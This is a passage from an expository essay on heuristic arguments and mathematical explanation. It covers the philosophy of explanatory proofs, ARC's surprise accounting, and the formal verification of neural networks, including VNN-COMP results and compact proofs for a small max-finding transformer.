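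An optimal program exists for every problem of this kind if we allow it a short hint that depends only on the size of the input. The hint can be the best short program, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. Kosoy has an explicit method for problems where we can generate random questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, we can multiply two random primes to get a number whose factors we know, although nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. The method tries every program up to some length $l$ on $l^4$ examples and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. For $l = 10$, it tests about 2,000 programs on 10,000 examples.

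Like a logical inductor, this method relies on whatever has worked before, but it needs a family of questions. For a single question, such as the twin prime conjecture, either the program that always answers "true" or the one that always answers "false" has no error, and Kosoy's definition doesn't help decide which.

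## When an argument explains and when it only gives evidence

Logical inductors rely on whatever has predicted well so far, so they can correctly predict whether a statement is true without explaining why. Sampling has the same limitation. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit that outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. This is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, but it does not show why. They find this evidence much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, since no overlooked relation could overturn it.

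A short proof would at least partly show this by identifying the features of the circuit that the result depends on, so an engineer could tell which changes are safe. With only the samples, the engineer would have to retest the circuit after every change.

### Sampling a scrambled circuit

An obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can see how. Sampling works as well on the obfuscated circuit as on the original because it uses only the outputs, but finding a proof about the obfuscated circuit is practically impossible.

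Christiano and colleagues sketch an argument for this. They assume an obfuscator so strong that if two circuits compute the same function, no efficient program can distinguish their scrambled versions. Let $C$ be a circuit that always outputs 1, and let $g$ be a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that maps exactly one input to all zeros. They build a second circuit, $C'$, that puts a 0 in front of its input and applies $g$. If the result is all zeros, $C'$ outputs 0, and otherwise it does what $C$ does.

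If the secret input of $g$ starts with a 1, $C'$ never outputs 0, so it computes the same function as $C$ and their scrambled versions look alike. If the secret input starts with a 0, $C'$ outputs 0 on exactly one input, but nobody can recognize this case without reversing $g$. The scrambled $C$ therefore also looks like a scrambled circuit that outputs 0 on one input. A program that could efficiently find proofs for the scrambled $C$ would tell the two apart, because the circuit that outputs 0 has no such proof.

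The person who scrambled the circuit can still prove that it always outputs 1, by revealing $C$ and showing that each step of the scrambling preserved its function, but this proof undoes the scrambling.

Removing the randomness from sampling does not make it more explanatory. We could test the circuit on a fixed list of inputs generated by a complicated formula. Cryptographers strongly believe that some such formulas give the right answer for every circuit of practical size. The calculation is as deterministic as a proof, but we learn no more about the circuit from it than from random samples.

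Whether an argument explains or only gives evidence depends on the direction of the reasoning. We make a deductive estimate by working forward from the circuit's definition to its outputs. When we sample, we observe the outputs and infer that something in the circuit must be producing them, without finding out what it is.

Deductive estimates and sampling can give very different numbers. Suppose we want the sum of $2^{256}$ terms and expect each to be 0. We compute 1,000 of them at random, and every one is 7. A purely deductive estimate of the sum rises by the 7,000 that these terms contribute. Sampling also treats them as evidence about the other terms and gives $7 \times 2^{256}$. That inference is sound only if the 1,000 terms are representative, whereas the deductive estimate does not depend on how we chose them.

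Christiano and colleagues cannot define "deductive" formally, and a sampling program would satisfy their basic definition of a heuristic estimator. They expect realistic reasoning to need both deduction and induction. They focus on deduction because it seems simpler to formalize and they hope it can explain why a machine learning system behaves as it does.

### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers have long distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle drew this distinction, and Proclus later applied it to Euclid. Euclid proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by extending one side and using the angle outside the triangle. Proclus objected that the outside angle could not be the cause, because the triangle has the same angles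 whether or not anyone extends the side.

Philosophers still have no agreed set of examples for testing theories of mathematical explanation. In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), Marc Lange contrasts this with the philosophy of science, which has standard examples of what does and does not count as an explanation.

In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes an object from others in its family. Changing the property should turn the proof into a proof about another member of the family. For example, if $\sqrt{2}$ were a fraction $a/b$, then $a^2 = 2b^2$. Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorization of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right, which is impossible. The same proof works for $\sqrt{12}$, because 3 appears once in 12. It correctly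 fails for $\sqrt{4}$, which is 2.

Michael Resnik and David Kushner replied in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the context, not only on the proof's own properties. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians consider explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's account.

Unlike Steiner, who judged single proofs, Philip Kitcher judged whole bodies of knowledge. He held that we explain by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. He counts only valid derivations, which excludes Cramér's random model of the primes even though it supports many conjectures. When Hafner and Mancosu applied Kitcher's account to three methods of proof about number systems that share the algebraic properties of the real numbers, the results contradicted the judgments of specialists.

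Lange doubts that all explanatory proofs have one thing in common. He looks for a striking feature of the theorem and asks whether the proof traces it to a similar feature of the problem. For instance, if $a + bi$ solves a polynomial equation with real coefficients, so does $a - bi$. We can prove this by multiplying everything out, but Lange finds the reason in a symmetry of arithmetic. Its rules stay the same when $i$ and $-i$ are exchanged, and so does an equation with real coefficients.

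Lange also argues that proofs by induction do not explain. To prove that $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$, we can check the case $n = 1$ and show that each case implies the next. We could also check $n = 5$ and argue upward and downward from there. If both proofs explain the formula, then the cases $n = 1$ and $n = 5$ help to explain each other. Explanations cannot be circular, and Lange sees no reason to prefer either starting point, so he concludes that neither proof explains. Alan Baker answered that the two proofs are not equally explanatory. Others reject Lange's unstated assumption that a general formula explains its instances.

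Mark Zelcer goes further than these critics and denies that mathematics has explanations like those in science. He argues that every account modelled on scientific explanation fails when applied to mathematics. Yet mathematicians often look for a new proof of a theorem they already accept because they want to know why it is true, so they value something beyond certainty, though it may not be the same thing every time.

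Christiano and colleagues do not take sides. They claim only that a proof is more like an explanation than a sample is, and this claim doesn't require a full theory of explanation. The point about context is also less of a problem for them, because they ask a fixed question: why does this circuit or network, with these parts, have this average output?

One popular test of an explanation is to ask what would have happened if the explaining fact had been false. In mathematics, this may require supposing something impossible, such as that 13 is not prime, and philosophers disagree about whether such suppositions mean anything. This difficulty hardly arises for circuits, because we can replace a gate and run the modified circuit.

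### Coincidences, real and apparent

Baker and Lange also study explanation by asking what makes a mathematical fact a coincidence. The thirteenth digits of $\pi$ and $e$, counting the one before the decimal point, are both 9. We can prove this by calculating each number, but the two calculations are unrelated. If the digits were independent, we would expect 1.3 matches among the first thirteen, and this is the only one. Roughly, Baker calls a fact accidental if it has no unified proof, while Lange calls it a coincidence if no single explanation covers all its parts.

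One of Lange's examples looks like a coincidence but is not. On a calculator's keypad, pick a row, column or diagonal, read its three digits in either direction, and then read them back, as in 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. Sixteen divisions prove this without giving a reason. But the three digits are always equally spaced, so we can write them as $a$, $a+d$ and $a+2d$, and the number is

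$$111111a + 12210d = 1221\,(91a + 10d).$$

Since $1221 = 3 \times 11 \times 37$, every such number is divisible by 37. The keypad matters only because its lines have equally spaced digits. The number 135531 is also divisible by 37, although 1, 3 and 5 are not in a line on the keypad.

Numbers that come very close to a whole number are a harder test. One is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

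A number chosen at random would be this close to a whole number less than twice in a trillion tries. Charles Hermite noticed this property of 163 in 1859, according to MathWorld's *Ramanujan Constant*. The reason comes from the j-function, which is important in the theory of elliptic curves. At a point corresponding to 163, its value is exactly $-640320^3$, and writing out the function as a series gives

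$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 640320^3 + 744 - 196884\,e^{-\pi\sqrt{163}} + \dots$$

The third term is about $7.5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is the distance from the nearest whole number, so the explanation gives the size of the gap as well as the reason for it. It also accounts for an apparently unrelated fact. Cook (2018) points out in *Almost prime generators and almost integers* that the same property of 163, which equals $4 \times 41 - 1$, explains why $n^2 - n + 41$ is prime for every $n$ from 1 to 40.

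The second example is $e^\pi - \pi = 19.9990999\ldots$. Plait (2007), in *epi - pi*, strongly suspected a coincidence, because anyone who tries enough expressions will find one near a whole number. About one number in 555 would be this close to a whole number by chance. According to *217*, explain xkcd's page on a comic strip that jokes about the number, someone found a reason in September 2023.

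The main idea is at least 25 years older. MathWorld's *Almost Integer* traces the steps to lecture notes that Noam Elkies wrote no later than 1998, and credits A. Doman with making them widely known in 2023. One set of Harvard notes, *The Riemann zeta function and its functional equation*, includes the key step as an exercise "for light relief". It comes from an identity for a rapidly shrinking sum:

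$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (8\pi k^2 - 2)\,e^{-\pi k^2} = 1.$$

The first term alone is 0.99966, so $e^\pi$ is close to $8\pi - 2$, and $e^\pi - \pi$ is close to $7\pi - 2$. This is near 20 because $7\pi$ is near 22.

The identity only partly explains the match. It does not explain why $7\pi$ is near a whole number. The estimate $8\pi - 2$ is too low by 0.0080, while replacing $7\pi$ with 22 adds 0.0089. These errors nearly cancel, which makes the final match about ten times closer than either step. In *Today I Learned*, dfoiler thinks this cancellation is a coincidence.

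### Whether an uncertain argument can explain

Under many traditional philosophical accounts, a heuristic argument could not explain anything. Aristotle held that to know why something is so, we must also know that it could not be otherwise. In the twentieth century, Carl Hempel's best-known account of explanation required a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of them a scientific law. A heuristic argument meets neither standard, because it relies on an unproven assumption of independence that is rarely exactly true. The same form of argument also led to the false conclusion about consecutive primes, so it is hard to see how it could show why anything is true.

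Christiano and colleagues think a heuristic argument can explain a result without proving it. In their view, a proof is illuminating because it shows the structure behind a result, which has little to do with ruling out error. If there are infinitely many twin primes, they think the likely reason is the one in the heuristic argument, that primes are common enough for pairs to keep occurring, and there may be no deeper reason to find. Some philosophers of science also require less of an explanation than Hempel did. Wesley Salmon persuaded many of them that an explanation need only give information about causes and doesn't have to be an argument.

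An example from physics supports Christiano and colleagues' view that an argument can explain something without proving it. Boltzmann's account of why a gas's entropy rises assumed molecular chaos, and mathematicians only began to prove that assumption for very dilute gases a century later. His argument seems to have explained the behavior of those gases before the proofs appeared, since the proofs confirmed the reason he had given.

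If so, a heuristic argument explains a result when its default assumptions are close enough to the truth, whether or not anyone can prove that they are. The argument about consecutive primes never explained anything, because its assumption was badly wrong. A drawback of this view is that we can have an explanation without being sure that we have one. A later discovery could also change the explanation without changing the estimate. Christiano and colleagues note that the twin prime conjecture might turn out to be true for a completely different reason. The first explanation might still be right, since a statement of the form "$A$ or $B$" can be true for two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

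### Measuring how much is explained

Some valid proofs explain far more than others. We can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying every input, but this replaces one unexplained fact with many, since we still do not know why each input gives 1. Christiano and colleagues call such a proof a bad explanation and conclude that explanation is a matter of degree.

The Alignment Research Center uses what it calls surprise accounting to measure how well an argument explains a behavior. The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. The total for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it had to work out for no apparent reason, plus the surprise that remains in the behavior given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

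The Center's example is a circuit whose eight inputs feed two halves. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among the connections, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a fair coin flip, this result would amount to 256 bits of surprise.

Noticing that the final gate is an OR greatly reduces the surprise, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying which of two types the gate is takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits.

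The NOT gates follow a pattern too. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other does not, and in later layers both halves have NOT gates in the same places. Each signal in one half therefore tends to be the opposite of its counterpart. With the AND and OR gates still treated as random, the correlation between counterparts shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 at the start to −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to only $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections, so the total hardly changes.

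In the last pattern, every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. "Not both" is the same as "not the first or not the second", so exchanging AND and OR while reversing the inputs reverses the output. One half is therefore the negation of the other, and one of the two is always TRUE. Describing this pattern takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates, and leaves nothing unexplained.

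| What we know | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern barely helps until we find the last pattern, so a search that kept only large improvements could miss the full explanation. Checking samples does not help at all by this measure. If we check 100 of the inputs, we add 100 bits of unexplained results to the explanation and leave 156 bits outside it, so the total is still 256.

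When the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing a behavior, there is no reason to keep looking for a better explanation. We can work out the amount of selection for the circuit, which the Center built by choosing one half at random, copying it in negated form, and joining the two with an OR gate. If someone chose the other half and the final gate at random, 23 two-way choices would have to come out right, which happens about once in 8.4 million tries. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized unrelated facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

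The same calculation shows that the partial reason for $e^\pi - \pi$ achieves little on its own. Being so close to a whole number counts as 9.1 bits. With the identity, the total is still 9.1, made up of 5.8 bits for the closeness of $7\pi$ to 22 and 3.3 bits for the cancellation of the errors. The partial reason helps when we also want to explain why $\sin 11$ is −0.99999, because the closeness of $7\pi$ to 22 explains that too and we need to count its 5.8 bits only once. This resembles Kitcher's idea that one pattern should account for many results.

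The measure is still incomplete. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues tried counting every step of an argument as a surprise, which gives an explanation $\pi$ of a statement $\varphi$ the score $\log G(\varphi \mid \pi) - |\pi|$, where $|\pi|$ is the argument's length. They considered this unreasonable as it stood, because some steps are coincidences and others are routine. The circuit example replaces length with a count of two-way choices, but the count leaves out the choice of which patterns to look for. "The halves differ in the first layer and match after that" is one of many patterns someone might have tried, and there is no rule for how much choosing it should add to the count.

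The starting figure of 256 bits also depends on treating the outputs for different inputs as independent, which they are not. Once we know the pattern, we can see that a random circuit of this shape has at least one chance in $2^{23}$ of always outputting TRUE, far more than one in $2^{256}$. People could work out the probabilities by hand in this small example, but for a network, the second part of the total would require a heuristic estimator that can turn any explanation into a probability, and nobody has one.

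## Why proofs about neural networks are too long or too weak

No program can turn every explanation of a network into a probability, but programs that check proofs have existed for decades. Researchers can also produce proofs for small networks. This is harder for larger networks because a proof has to hold for every input it covers. Going through the inputs in many small groups takes too long, and treating large groups at once usually gives a weak result.

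### The worst case

A typical property to verify is that the output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. A single input whose output breaks the limits refutes the claim. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe none exists.

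Their proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. Let each input be 1 for true or 0 for false. For the clause "$x$ or $y$ or $z$", the network computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y - z),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For "not $x$" it uses $1 - x$. It then adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output is $n$ only if every clause is true. Extra neurons exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could always tell whether the output can reach $n$ could therefore tell whether any such formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Averages are no easier to compute, since the fraction of true-or-false inputs that give $n$ is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

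This result concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier. Katz and his co-authors tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, and each neuron is either on or off, which allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. For 41 of the networks, Reluplex proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex considered the two states of a neuron separately about 1.5 million times, far fewer than the worst case would require.

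Verifiers have since become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools also gave the right answer for each of 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a verifier can handle a particular network.

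### How bounds loosen

The simplest way to prove limits on a network's output is to track the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 9 and 11. Its first layer computes

$$s = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2} + 10,$$

and its second computes $s + d - 10$ and $s - d + 10$. These are just $a$ and $b$ again. All the values are positive, so the ReLU step changes nothing.

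The interval method correctly finds that $s$ and $d$ are each between 9 and 11. It then concludes that $s + d - 10$ could be as high as $11 + 11 - 10 = 12$. In fact $s$ is 11 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 11, and then $d$ is 10. Because the method treats the two ranges separately, it allows combinations that can never occur. If the network repeats the same two layers, the bounds get worse each time:

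| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 2 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 12 |
| 4 | 9 to 11 | 6 to 14 |
| 6 | 9 to 11 | 2 to 18 |
| 8 | 9 to 11 | 0 to 26 |

We could use this method to prove that the output never exceeds 15 for the four-layer network, but not for the six-layer one.

The presumption of independence also ignores the relation between $s$ and $d$, but it still gives the correct variance at every depth. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently with variance $v$, then $s$ and $d$ each have variance $v/2$. Treating $s$ and $d$ as independent then gives each output a variance of $v$. But this estimate only describes how much the output typically varies, so it cannot guarantee that the output never exceeds 15.

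Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs, so they can tell that $s + d - 10$ is always $a$. This is exact as long as no neuron switches between on and off. If a ReLU neuron's input can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output follows a bent line, which the verifier has to enclose between straight ones. The lowest straight line above it is $(x+1)/2$, which allows an output of 1/2 at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0. This slack accumulates over the layers too. A verifier can remove it by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, but the number of cases may double with every neuron it splits.

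### What verifiers can prove today

The best tools in the 2025 competition combine straight-line bounds with this kind of splitting. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, whose developers are mostly at the University of Illinois. Its results on five of the sets give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
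| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the right label | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a region of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image | 100 | 29 | 71 |
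| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 unsettled. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the tool's developers contributed the questions about the transformers and the 100-label classifiers, and left out those that a simple method could settle. The transformers were simplified to make verification easier, with only two or three layers.

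For the image networks, each proof covers only images very close to one given image, so it does not give the network's accuracy over all images. Some proofs in the competition cover every possible input, but mainly for networks that take only a few numbers as input. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions about whether small networks correctly certify a control system as safe in every state, each described by two to six numbers.

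Even a claimed proof may be wrong. One set consisted of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties. Kaulen and colleagues also found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer but not on another. Their long-term goals for the competition include proofs that another program can check. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, but no report of its results seems to be available yet.

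### Proofs about finding the largest number

Most verifiers use only a network's weights and general facts about its architecture. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding how a particular network works reduces the computation needed to prove its average accuracy over all inputs.

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, which is few enough to check them all. The transformers started from different random weights and gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs on average.

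The network has a single layer, which uses a step called attention. Attention assigns a share to each number in the input and combines information about the numbers in those proportions. In the trained copies, raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, so 40 gets roughly 480 times the share of 35. The network then copies the number with the largest share to its output. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses attention and has almost no effect.

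Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The general argument is short, so the length of the proof depends almost entirely on the calculation. Gross and his co-authors devised 102 strategies and tried them on all 151 copies. The average results for a selection of them, together with the trivial proof, are:

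| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without regrouping | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic for attention and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |
| Trivial | None | 0% |

The names describe how proof length grows with the number of possible values, which is 64 here. At this size, the proofs shorter than the cubic one all take nearly the same number of operations, and the shorter strategies would have an advantage only with many more values.

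The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention blends its inputs. For example, suppose an input's largest number is 50, its last number is 20, and its other two numbers are 30 and 45. Two simpler cases replace the 30 and 45 with either two 30s or two 45s. If the network is right in both cases, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it is also right about the original input. The proof therefore only has to check about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It counts an input as wrong if any of its simpler cases fails, even if the network gets that input right, so the accuracy it proves is slightly lower than the true accuracy.

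A subcubic proof cannot go through all these combinations of three numbers. It handles two numbers at a time, finds the worst case for each part of the network separately, and adds the results. This has the same problem as the interval bounds, because the worst cases of two parts may require different values of the same number.

Regrouping the parts can tighten the bound. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $z - y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is −1 or 1. Their sum is always $z$, so it is at least −1. But the separate minimums are 0 and −11, which only guarantee a sum of at least −11. The second part averages $-y$ over the two values of $z$. If we move that average into the first part, the first part becomes 0 and the second becomes $z$, so the separate minimums add up to the true minimum of −1. Regrouping raised the accuracy that the subcubic proof could establish from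 34.9% to 70.2%.

The method also works for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is the most encouraging result of the experiment, because understanding the network replaced a calculation too large to carry out.

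### Small errors with no pattern

The shortest proofs failed because of parts of the network that hardly affect its answers. One proof strategy approximated the direct path by a simple pattern and used a standard bound for the remainder, which reduced the proven accuracy to 0.0003%. A more careful bound on the remainder raised it to 63.3%.

Attention caused a harder problem. A table of 64 by 64 entries determines how much attention each number gets. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the table, whose largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. But the table is the product of four smaller tables, and a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues therefore approximated each of the four separately and bounded what the approximations left out. The resulting bound on the error in the full table was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,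 so the proof established nothing useful.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Each entry in the product of the four tables is a sum of $32^3$ terms, or 32,768. If the terms are 1 or −1 without any pattern, the sum typically has a magnitude of around 181, the square root of that number. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for all of them being the same, which would give a magnitude of 32,768. Adding layers would multiply this gap further.

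Gross and his co-authors suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, reports that a heuristic estimate for this network came much closer to its true accuracy than the worst-case bounds did. The Center concludes that guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross and his co-authors consider it an open question whether their approach can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can.

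The experiment gave some support to that view. Among proofs of the same type, the proven accuracy was higher for copies of the network in which attention followed the simple pattern more closely. So even at a fixed length, a more accurate account of the network gave a better guarantee. But the experiment covered only one network design and one task, so it does not show whether the errors have no short explanation or nobody has explained them yet.

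### Addition on a clock and other groups

Two later papers apply the approach to other small networks. The first, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), studies networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. This task is a standard test for interpretability, but according to the paper, earlier accounts did not explain how the network's ReLU layer produces the numbers that the rest of the explanation needs. One of them described the layer by going through every input, which is no shorter than listing everything the layer does. The paper instead explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of strips.

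*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) considers a wider class of tasks, in which a network learns to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the ways to reorder five cards. The paper found a good deal of structure that earlier explanations of these networks had missed. Its new explanation led to short proofs of accuracy for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a useful bound on accuracy turned out not to work in the way the explanation proposed. Attempting a proof was therefore a good test of the explanation, even when the proof failed.

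### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

A proof that thousands of small error terms don't add up has to rule out every relation among them that could make them add up. The Alignment Research Center compares this to several famous problems in mathematics where the expected answer seems to follow from a lack of structure, but nobody can prove that the structure is absent.

A heuristic estimate gives a 63% chance that some 256-bit input to the scrambling function SHA-256 produces all zeros. If such an input exists, it is a short proof, but nobody knows a much faster way to find it than trying inputs one by one. If none exists, the obvious proof checks all $2^{256}$ inputs, which would take about $4 \times 10^{42}$ years at $10^{27}$ inputs per second. A shorter proof would have to use some regularity in the function, and its designers tried to remove any regularities.

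The Collatz problem, by contrast, has infinitely many cases. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, repeating the rule gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. In 1937 Lothar Collatz asked whether every starting number reaches 1. Computers have confirmed that all numbers up to more than $10^{20}$ do.

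There is a simple heuristic argument that the numbers should shrink. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. If we treat the result as a random even number, we can halve it exactly once with probability 1/2, exactly twice with probability 1/4, and so on, for an average of two halvings. One tripling and two halvings multiply the number by about 3/4. A proof would have to show that no starting number has a pattern that lets it escape this trend forever. In 2019 Terence Tao proved that almost all starting numbers eventually reach a value very small compared with where they started, but his theorem allows exceptions.

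If we multiply by 5 instead of 3, the same argument gives a factor of 5/4, so the numbers should usually grow. Starting from 7, they seem to grow forever, though nobody has proved it. But starting from 13, they return to 13 after ten steps. The heuristic argument is probably right about most starting numbers, but a few have structure that it doesn't account for. John Conway showed in 1972 that no program can decide every such question for more general rules of this kind.

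A network with a finite set of possible inputs is more like SHA-256, since trying every input would always give a proof. Some short proofs about trained networks may still be strong, though. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to resist analysis, whereas training favors weights that perform a task, and the transformer that finds the largest number turned out to have a simple pattern. Mathematicians can also sometimes prove that structure is absent. The Center's list includes the spread of a gas, and for very dilute gases, Deng, Hani and Ma have proved that the particles remain nearly independent. But that proof took about 150 years to find, and it describes a limit in which the particles become smaller and more numerous, rather than one particular set of numbers like the weights of a trained network.

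### Networks built for verification

Researchers who work on verification can train a network so that proofs about it become easier. In one common method, the training program computes interval bounds around each example and penalizes the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This discourages weights like those in the example with $a$ and $b$, which mix two numbers and then separate them again. Several networks in the 2025 competition had this kind of training. Others, such as two-level lattice networks, have an architecture that fast specialized algorithms can verify.

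Such methods can reduce accuracy. The two small vision transformers in the competition were trained to resist changes to their inputs, and one was also trained with a penalty based on interval bounds. They assign about 60% of ordinary test images to the correct one of ten categories, whereas good image networks get well over 95% on the same test. Part of the gap is due to the transformers' small size.

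It may also be enough to prove something narrower than the accuracy of a whole system. For example, it is useful to prove that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. The team that contributed the sentence classifier proposes using small verified networks to filter what people type before it reaches a larger language model. One of the team's two classifiers recognizes when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions.

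For controllers and filters, this is a good answer to the objection that proofs are too long, but it does not extend easily to the large model behind a filter. The sentence classifier has only 4,000 parameters because a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. The proof also covers only a box around the variants of a sentence that the team generated, so a new way of asking the same question may fall outside it. Even after training aimed at these boxes, the classifier got at least one point wrong in 647 of the 1,080.

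## Finding explanations during training rather than afterwards

A short heuristic explanation of a network's behavior may exist even when every useful proof about the network is too long. ARC's researchers believe that such an explanation always exists, and that the best time to look for it is during training.

### Why an explanation should exist

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, up to any given point, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 nearly always outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Every prime except 2 leaves one of these remainders, and there is no obvious reason for either to be more common. Below ten million, 332,398 primes leave remainder 3 and 332,180 leave remainder 1. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861 and loses it at 26,863.

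Mathematicians needed many decades to find the reason. The two sides balance when powers of primes are counted along with the primes, with the square of a prime counting half. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, so all the squares fall on that side, which must have fewer primes to compensate. The squares of 445 odd primes are below ten million, which predicts a lead of about 222. The prediction is often less accurate, because the balance also fluctuates. Below one million, the predicted lead is 84 and the actual lead is 147. According to ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

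In 2022, ARC's researchers conjectured that every true regularity in mathematics has a heuristic reason of this kind, whether or not it has a proof. In terms of an ideal estimator $G$, some arguments may push the probability of a true statement $\varphi$ toward zero, but further arguments can always bring it back up:

$$\inf_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\sup_{\pi_{n+1},\dots,\pi_m} G(\varphi \mid \pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) > 0.$$

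Suppose a search found no twin primes beyond some huge number. After enough failures, experience alone would lead anyone to stop expecting more. The conjecture is the stronger claim that there would also be some overlooked reason why $x$ and $x+2$ are never both prime beyond that number.

An estimator can satisfy this condition in uninteresting ways, such as never returning 0 without a disproof or always following the longest argument. The condition is also deliberately weak, because some statements are true for no reason. Exactly one of the $2^k$ possible statements specifying a number's first $k$ binary digits is true, and if the digits are random enough, no argument can pick it out. ARC's researchers therefore expect the probability of a true statement to recover only to around $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the statement's length in bits. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, applies the same idea to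 coincidences. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, about ten of the 1,024 possibilities of that length will occur by chance, and they need no explanation.

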